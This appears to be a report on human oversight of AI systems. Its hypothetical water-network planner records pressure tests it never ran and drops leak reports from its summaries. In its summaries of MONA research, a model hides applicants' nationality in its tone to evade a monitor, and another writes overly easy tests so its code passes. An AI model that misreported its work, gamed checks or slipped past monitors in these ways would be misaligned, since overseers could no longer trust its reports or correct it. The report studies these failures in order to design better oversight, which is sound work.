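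*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) provides more direct evidence about unfamiliar cases. It presents new, simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

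People collectively solved all of the games, though each participant did not necessarily solve every one. In March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

The size of this gap was partly due to how the test was built, so it is weaker evidence than it first appeared for the human advantage described in the 1951 list. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the designers intend every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen this way can show that people are better on some unfamiliar problems, but not that they are better on unfamiliar problems in general.

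By September, the gap had mostly closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness gives all models the same conditions and lets them carry forward only the notes they select. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

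Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings had already tripled Sol's scores. Some of the apparent human advantage in the spring may therefore have come from a test set-up that discarded the models' reasoning between moves.

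Before releasing the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games.

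Training on similar puzzles could account for some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs that this had happened with the two earlier versions of the test. When Google's Gemini 3 model received grids of numbers, it correctly named the colours that the test uses for them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the test or its colours. The resulting ability can still be useful, but such training can make a case familiar to a system without making it any more familiar to the people overseeing it.

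On this evidence, designers can't assume that people will keep a general advantage on unfamiliar problems. It's still uncertain how well the result carries over to real emergencies. As ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are far simpler than the real world. They also wait for the player's next move, whereas conditions in a failing chemical plant keep changing while operators decide what to do.

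Another difference may matter more for oversight. Every game in the test is new, so a model can begin by exploring, whereas in the earlier example of a million cases, an unfamiliar one arrives among a thousand or so that look routine. A system that is excellent at working out new rules may not use that skill if it treats an unfamiliar case as routine, as KataGo apparently did with the ring of stones. People may therefore increasingly contribute by noticing that something is wrong, and less by solving the problem afterwards. That role is narrower than improvising, and it requires an alertness that people find hard to maintain.

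### Losing skill through lack of practice

People who hand a task to an AI system may also become worse at it, including at the parts they need in order to take over. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun to use AI to help detect adenomas. The researchers compared only procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

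This is what one would expect to see if the doctors had come to rely on the AI. But the study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both might be expected to fall if the doctors had really lost skill. The study is a reason to investigate further but not good evidence of how large the effect is.

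Evidence from aviation is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those are the abilities pilots need when they take over from the autopilot to deal with an unfamiliar problem.

Calculators give less cause for concern. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using them improved students' skills. But people using a calculator still decide what to calculate, while a language model can write the whole analysis. It is still unclear whether that difference matters.

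The obvious remedy is practice. The World Economic Forum recommends that people who use AI at work regularly do the task without it, as pilots do when they fly manually. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or use a simulator.

If an AI system is useful, practising without it on real cases harms some patients. Suppose the AI increases the share of procedures in which doctors find an adenoma by five percentage points, and doctors do one procedure in ten without it to stay in practice. Over 1,000 procedures, they will miss adenomas in about five patients that they would have found with the AI. If the AI is unavailable in 20 of the 1,000, and lost skill would lower detection by six points in those, practice prevents only about one miss. On these figures, practice on patients is worthwhile only if the same skill helps doctors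 notice what the AI overlooks during ordinary use. Practising on recordings would avoid most of the harm. If the AI doesn't improve detection, as one randomised trial of similar systems found, working without it doesn't harm patients.

All of this assumes there is a skill to preserve. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. A doctor who has used AI since medical school may never learn to find adenomas unaided. A study that compares the same doctors before and after the AI arrives can't detect that problem. Doing a few procedures without the AI may not be enough to teach someone who has never done the work alone.

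## One oversight task designed under each view

An organisation that sets up human oversight can ask people to judge the AI's work, or to supply facts, set priorities, help with unfamiliar cases and decide when to stop. A hypothetical example shows how much the design depends on that choice.

Suppose a city has 10,000 sections of water pipe. Each year about 200 burst, and the city can afford to replace 200 as a precaution. If its engineers chose those 200, they would catch 40 of the sections about to burst, while an AI planner would catch 80. The planner also handles smaller repairs, about 50 jobs a week in all. It writes a plan for each job, schedules the crews, closes valves remotely and records what it did. The engineers can't match its forecasts, but they can usually follow a plan for a single repair.

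### The two designs

Under the judging view, engineers check five randomly chosen plans a week. An AI critic lists possible flaws in each, and the engineers decide whether the plan is sound. The city blocks the plans they reject, and the developer uses all their verdicts to train the planner.

Under the wider view, crews report what they find when they dig. Residents' representatives set priorities, such as whether to accept longer interruptions in return for lower bills. The planner, or a separate monitor, escalates unusual cases to an engineer on duty. A named operations manager can stop any job.

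| | Judging design | Wider design |
|---|---|---|
| What people are asked | Is this plan sound? | What is in the ground? What matters most to residents? What should we do in this unusual case? Should the work stop? |
| What they are shown | The plan, the data behind it and the critic's objections | Crews see the site, representatives see what each priority would cost, and the engineer and manager see reports on individual jobs |
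| When they are consulted | Weekly, on a random tenth of the plans | Crews at every job, representatives every few months, the engineer when a case is escalated, the manager at any time |
| Who is chosen | The engineers who are best at judging plans | People who are on site, speak for residents, can handle unusual cases or have authority over the work |
| How success is measured | How often later inspections confirm the verdicts | How often reports improve a plan, whether the work follows the priorities, and how fast a stop order takes effect |
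| How it fails | Engineers approve convincing mistakes or reject good plans | Reports go missing, unusual cases look routine, or the manager never learns of a reason to stop |

Under the judging design, the city can mainly track how accurate the verdicts are. The wider design has no equivalent measure, so crews could file reports for years without improving a single plan, and the city might not notice. To find out, it would have to record which reports changed a plan and have someone judge whether the changes were improvements.

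### If the planner is honestly mistaken

Suppose the city's records list one district's cast-iron pipes as replaced with plastic in 1995, but the contractor never finished the job. The planner rates the remaining iron pipes as safe and plans no work on them.

The judging design will probably miss this mistake because the engineers check plans, and there is no plan here to check. They could also sample pipes that the planner has left alone, but they and the critic would be reading the same false records. The wider design can catch the mistake only if a crew digs there. A crew fixing a nearby leak may dig up an iron joint and report it, and the planner can then raise its estimate for the whole district.

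Other mistakes are easier to find on paper. If a plan specifies a coupling that can't withstand the pressure in the pipe, a crew might fit it without noticing, while an engineer with a critic's help is more likely to spot the problem. Still, engineers who check a tenth of the plans and recognise half of the faulty ones they check will block only 5% of all faulty plans. Their verdicts help more if the planner keeps making the same mistake, because the developer can then correct it in all future plans.

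Engineers' verdicts therefore remain useful when the error is visible in the plan, and crews' reports remain useful when the planner's data is wrong. Escalation helps little in either case because both jobs look routine. The representatives' priorities remain valid but don't correct the mistake, and the manager can stop the work only after someone else notices the problem.

### If the planner misreports what it did

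Suppose the planner is meant to run a pressure test after each repair, but its training rewarded it for finishing jobs. It has learned to record a pass for some tests it never ran.

The engineers are now judging a false record. If the record is complete and consistent, more skilled engineers won't find the problem, and neither will a critic that reads the same record. The software agent that hid its error messages created the same problem for its rater.

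The wider design can fail in the same way. Suppose crews dictate their reports into an app, and the planner summarises them for the manager. A crew reports that a joint was still leaking when they left, and the summary omits it. The crew had the first-hand knowledge that the wider view values, but it never reached the person who could act on it. The manager can still stop the job but knows of no reason to. Escalation also fails if the planner decides which cases are unusual. The priorities still accurately describe what the representatives want, but the representatives can't tell whether the planner followed them.

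First-hand knowledge can protect against misreporting only if it reaches someone by a route that the planner doesn't control. For example, the app could ask each crew whether they saw the pressure test, and a simple separate program could compare their answers with the planner's records. Suppose the planner records 50 tests a week and invents 5% of them, crews are present for 80% of jobs, and they answer wrongly 2% of the time. The program would find about three mismatches a week, about two of them from invented tests, which is few enough for someone to investigate.

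This check relies on a verdict, because the crew's answer shows whether the planner's record is true. But the crew can give that answer just by having been there, without understanding the network or the planner's forecasts. The judging view is right that someone has to catch the false record, but doing so here takes very little of the skill needed to plan the repairs.

The manager also needs a way to stop work without going through the planner. If the stop order reaches crews and valves only through the planner, the planner could report that work has stopped when it hasn't. The manager should be able to phone the crews, who should be able to close the valves by hand.

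### If conditions change

Suppose the city switches to a new reservoir with more corrosive water. The planner and the engineers both learned from decades of pipe bursts under the old supply, so the engineers may approve outdated plans with full confidence. Their verdicts remain useful only if they learn about the change and understand its effects.

The city can also detect the problem by counting bursts. Suppose half of all bursts used to happen in the tenth of pipes that the planner ranked as most likely to burst. If only four of the next month's 16 bursts are in that group, something has probably changed. At the old rate, four or fewer would be in that group in about 4% of such months, or roughly once every two years. This test needs no expert judgement, but it takes a month of bursts to give a warning.

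Crews may notice sooner because they see corroded joints before the pipes burst. Residents' priorities may also change. If the new reservoir is smaller, they may care more about small leaks that waste water than about occasional bursts. Last year's verdicts won't reflect that change, but representatives can tell the planner about it if they meet soon enough.

Escalation is less reliable in this case, because hundreds of pipes may become unusual in the same month and overwhelm the engineer on duty, much as the power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. The manager can still stop the work, but that helps less because the pipes keep corroding in the meantime. The city could return to the engineers' own list of pipes, but nobody knows whether that list would be better under the new conditions.

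### Rewarding steps that people can foresee to be good

Both designs try to catch misreporting after the planner has learned it. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes some of the incentive to misreport. The AI learns as if only the current step mattered, and people supply the foresight by rewarding steps they expect to be useful later.

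Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards for successive steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the choice of step 1 on

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it on

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Nothing that happens after the step affects its reward.

Suppose the planner first chooses where to put a pressure sensor and then repairs a joint, earning more reward for the repair if the sensor shows good pressure. Engineers give an approval of 0.8 to a sensor at the joint and 0.5 to one further upstream, where the pressure always looks fine. The repair earns 0.6 with the sensor at the joint and 1.0 with it upstream. In ordinary training with these approvals and γ = 1, the joint placement totals 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and the upstream placement totals 0.5 + 1.0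 = 1.5, so the planner learns to put the sensor upstream. Under MONA, only the approvals of 0.8 and 0.5 count towards the choice of placement, so the planner learns to put the sensor at the joint.

The engineers only had to see no good reason for the upstream position, even if they didn't recognise it as a trick. MONA is a mixed design because it depends on human judgement but deals with the limits of that judgement by restricting what the AI learns, so people don't have to detect every bad plan.

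Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on small tasks in which cheating took more than one step. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

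After ordinary training, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality. The experiment is a fairly close laboratory version of a planner that filters what its overseers see, though the researchers deliberately designed it so that cheating would earn more reward.

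In another task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

The approval must not depend on how the step turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten text, the hidden signals returned. The city's engineers would therefore have to approve a sensor position before seeing the repair's test result. The city could still count bursts to decide whether to keep using the planner, as long as it kept the counts out of the planner's reward.

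MONA doesn't prevent all misreporting. One false entry is enough to record a pass for a test that never happened, and an engineer who believes the entry will approve it. The planner still benefits from making a proposal sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for people to evaluate and using other methods against cheating within a step. They also warn that a model may cheat over several steps for reasons that didn't come from this part of its training.

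MONA also reduces performance, because the AI won't learn good strategies whose value people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In the water network, the planner might discover that replacing one healthy valve would reduce pressure surges and prevent ten bursts. If the engineers saw no reason to replace the valve, a planner trained with MONA would learn to leave it alone.

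The same problem affects the forecasts, because engineers who approved only replacements that made sense to them would lose much of the planner's advantage. The city could limit this loss by training the forecasts on records of past bursts, which the planner can't alter, and using MONA only for the planner's actions. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, whose risks they considered limited.

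Imperfect approval may reduce performance further. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses another of the original tasks, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the published results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

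When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have helped. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

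### What an overseer needs

Every version of the water case relies on people who are able to do what the design asks of them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. For the operations manager, the conditions are as follows:

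- Causal power means that her actions make a difference. A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives her none.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that she can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
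- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account. A bonus for every finished repair could work against this.

Sterz and colleagues don't treat competence as a separate condition, because they understand it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions largely cover. How much expertise epistemic access requires depends on the role. An engineer who judges plans has to understand them well enough to see their flaws. The manager may only need a crew to phone and say that a street is flooding, and she can act on that without being able to forecast bursts.

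The four conditions therefore don't assume the judging view. They also allow for social understanding, because Sterz and colleagues say epistemic access can include knowledge of social and cultural norms. But their account is about people who reduce risks, so it fits the manager better than the representatives, who decide which risks and inconveniences residents will accept.

A planner that misreports its work takes away the manager's epistemic access but may leave her with the authority to stop a job, a clear head and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account she isn't responsible for failing to prevent a flood that the false records hid from her. The city's rules may blame her anyway. Her accountability can also affect how she works. If she has to justify every override in writing,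 she may check more carefully, or she may stop overriding the planner.

In the wider design, the crew has the knowledge and the manager has the power, so neither is an effective overseer alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as often distributed in this way, with some people watching individual outputs, others looking for trends over weeks, and others enforcing the rules. Each person then has to know less, but oversight also depends on communication between them. If the planner carries the messages, it controls that communication.

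The judging design puts more strain on motivation and attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases. They also wanted a clearer role, more insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers.

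The workshops recorded people's experiences in a short exercise, so they don't show which approach catches more errors. But they suggest that engineers who check five plans properly may stay more engaged than engineers who have to glance at all 50.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

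- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions, although its penalties give organisations a reason to comply.

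Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems without changing Article 14's wording. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the amended Act contains both dates.

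The earlier date would probably apply to the water planner. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, as *EU AI Omnibus* notes, but an AI system used in water supply counts only if it is a "safety component". Under the 2026 amendments, a system used solely to improve efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The planner closes valves that supply homes and hospitals, so its failure could be dangerous, even though the city might describe it as a way to save money.

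Article 14 combines the judging view with part of the wider view. Monitoring for anomalies, resisting over-reliance and interpreting output all help people judge the system, though none requires an overseer to match the system at the task. The powers to override and stop the system give people authority. But the list includes no duty to supply facts from the site or to speak for the people affected. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it omits the system's inputs, which can matter as much as its outputs. The manager could interpret every forecast correctly and still not know that some iron pipes are recorded as plastic.

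## Oversight in use: coding agents, medical consultations and AI research

Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do. What they do in practice is best documented so far for programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands on the user's computer.

### Approving each command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. The user saw each command, such as one to delete a folder, and approved or refused it before it ran. This is a very pure form of the judging design, because a human judges every step.

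Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users were clicking without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't show that. If 3% of commands were bad and users refused exactly those, the rate would also be 97%. To tell careful from careless approval, someone has to insert a command known to be bad.

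Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic published four of the counts in this table, and the rest are calculated from them by subtraction.

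| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The human reviewers look even worse when their catches are compared with the classifier's. Stopping a command whenever either the reviewers or the classifier objected would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the reviewers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The opportunity, as the term is used for routers, was about 0.6% (six of 1,053).

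Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he would like independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

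Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, they would have caught such actions in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making the auto mode rate higher.

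Many users had already given up manual review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for those users the alternative to a classifier was often no check.

In auto mode, people can still write rules about what the classifier must never allow, and Claude Code goes back to asking them after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read a rare, important request more carefully than a routine one. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which hints that they do. But a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejections led to better software.

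### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users had moved away from approving every step before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the company's own usage data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

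Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks that need more human input.

The reasons for stopping show more clearly what people contribute. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The last column is a rough interpretation, not part of Anthropic's data.

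| Who stopped the work, and why | Share of that party's stops | What the person supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Preference |
| Claude, to get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Context |
| Claude, to clarify a vague request | 13% | Preference |
| Claude, to get missing passwords or access | 12% | Access |
| Claude, to get approval | 11% | Verdict |
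| The user, to add technical context or corrections | 32% | Context or verdict |
| The user, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Rescue |
| The user, to change the requirements | 5% | Preference |

Only about one in nine of Claude's own stops was a request for approval. In most of the others, Claude asked for something that better programming skill wouldn't supply, such as a password or a decision about what the user wanted. This supports the wider view, though less strongly than it might seem from the percentages, because a choice between two approaches may have a right answer that the agent could find by itself, and with more access it could collect its own test results.

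Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be asking at the right moments. An agent that asks when it is unsure won't ask about its confident mistakes, and a router that relies on the AI's confidence has the same weakness.

Nobody has measured how much the interruptions help. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes. Researchers could measure the effect directly by restarting the agent from the point of an interruption without the user's message and comparing the result with the original. That should be feasible in programming, where tests can check much of the work.

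It would be harder for agents that do office work, about which much less is known. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic could see on its developer platform, while business, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most. Anthropic nevertheless announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

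Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that users can monitor agents well for long. Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them. The paper cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. The paper's argument is based on earlier research, and it doesn't measure how quickly oversight declines.

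Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at strategic points, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating overseers. Anthropic addresses the same fatigue by relieving people of routine approvals. The two approaches could work together, since people who no longer approve routine commands have more attention for a few well-chosen pauses.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to conclude that a user needs to know what an agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and intervene in time. Timing matters because the user sets the goal but the agent decides how to pursue it, so its work can drift from the goal without any single step looking alarming. Suppose an agent starts discarding unusual samples on Monday and a biologist notices on Friday. She can recognise the mistake and stop the agent,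 but four days of analysis already depend on the mistake. The fieldwork is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens or how often people catch it.

### Reviewing an AI's conversations

People can also review an AI system's work after it has finished. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week, each tutor read at least five of the conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. This feedback combined judgments about the answers with preferences about how to teach.

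The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. Their feedback changed the assistant only once during the whole period, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The researchers then altered the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a way to share conversations with other tutors created a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if overseers never learn what their interventions change. The study was about the tutors' experience, so it doesn't show whether their feedback improved the assistant.

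Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the effect of review more directly in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They tested a version of AMIE, which interviews patients by text chat. This version took the patient's history but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced physician read and edited both, then either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

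The patients were actors following 60 scripted cases. Two comparison groups, one of less experienced physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview. Other physicians rated both the original and the edited notes.

The overseers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, but they thought half of its treatment plans needed a clinically important edit. They added tests, sent patients to more urgent care, corrected invented details and cut long explanations.

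On average, this editing didn't significantly improve the diagnoses or the plans. The raters thought it improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When people had conducted the interview, editing improved the diagnosis in 12 cases for the physicians and 10 for the other group. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate before editing. By an automatic check against the scripts, its leading diagnosis was right 82% of the time, compared with 53% and 63% for the two human groups.

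This is what the judging view predicts, since the overseers' verdicts added less when the work under review was better. But the raters may have marked down edits that a clinic would want. Overseers often deleted AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis to shorten the note, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups of physicians had different uses for the notes in mind. Vedadi and colleagues also report that overseers consistently corrected the invented details, and one such correction could matter more than many wording changes.

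The design also let the overseers do little more than give verdicts. They couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions, and in interviews they said they wanted more direct contact. The patients were actors with scripted medical histories, so the study couldn't measure what a doctor who has known a patient for years would add. The design did preserve the physician's authority, since patients received no diagnosis until a physician had authorised it. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole text consultation had in an earlier study.

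Researchers have since tried AMIE with real patients who came to a primary care clinic with urgent concerns. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that people supervised the conversations in real time, ready to stop any that became unsafe, and never stopped one. This doesn't show how good they would have been at stopping unsafe conversations, because either none occurred or the supervisors failed to notice one.

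AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, who had access to health records that AMIE lacked. The comparison can't separate the physicians' skill from their information, so it doesn't show whether the records helped them. Without the records, they might have done worse than AMIE.

### Human roles in automated AI research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". In this report's terms, people supply preferences and hold the authority to decide what is worth studying.

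Humans contribute more on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Some interventions may have rescued a task from failure, while others may have supplied a missing fact or a small correction. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often people intervened and the task still failed.

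Anthropic publishes a different self-reported measure, rated by its own models. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out that Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They note that the person doesn't have to understand the result. They make a similar objection to counting interventions. A researcher who tells an agent to try again because a graph looks wrong has intervened, but may not know what the code does.

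*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of what agents achieve without such help, based on two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way. People chose the questions beforehand and judged the results at the end, but nobody corrected the agents' direction in between.

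The test is consistent with the idea that this correction is what people contribute to research, but it doesn't measure what a researcher's guidance would have added, because it had no second group of agents working with that guidance. Two papers are also a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The graders had spent months on their own answers and may have been hard on other approaches, although they were also unusually well placed to see what was missing.

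### Checking whether people understand the work

People have to keep up with research to redirect it or approve its results. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They looked for the same trend in public AI projects on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to shared code and review each other's proposals.

People reviewed about 80% of the proposals that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 rate on these proposals and to 36% on proposals that showed signs of AI use. Over the same period, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled. These figures suggest that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before, but across far more code.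 This inference is rough because the figures describe different groups, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. Accounts that submitted hundreds of proposals a quarter, often with automated tools, received much less review. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of their proposals.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would work inside an AI laboratory and follow six steps:

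1. The auditors, who need expertise comparable to that of the staff, learn the laboratory's systems and methods.
2. They follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and watch for signs that people have stopped reading what agents produce.
3. They choose a piece of work to audit, such as a new mix of training data, either at random or because something about it worries them. It may include hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it.
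4. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. If the team fails, the laboratory pauses development of that work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
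6. A review board looks for trends across audits, checks the auditors' own work and updates the standards.

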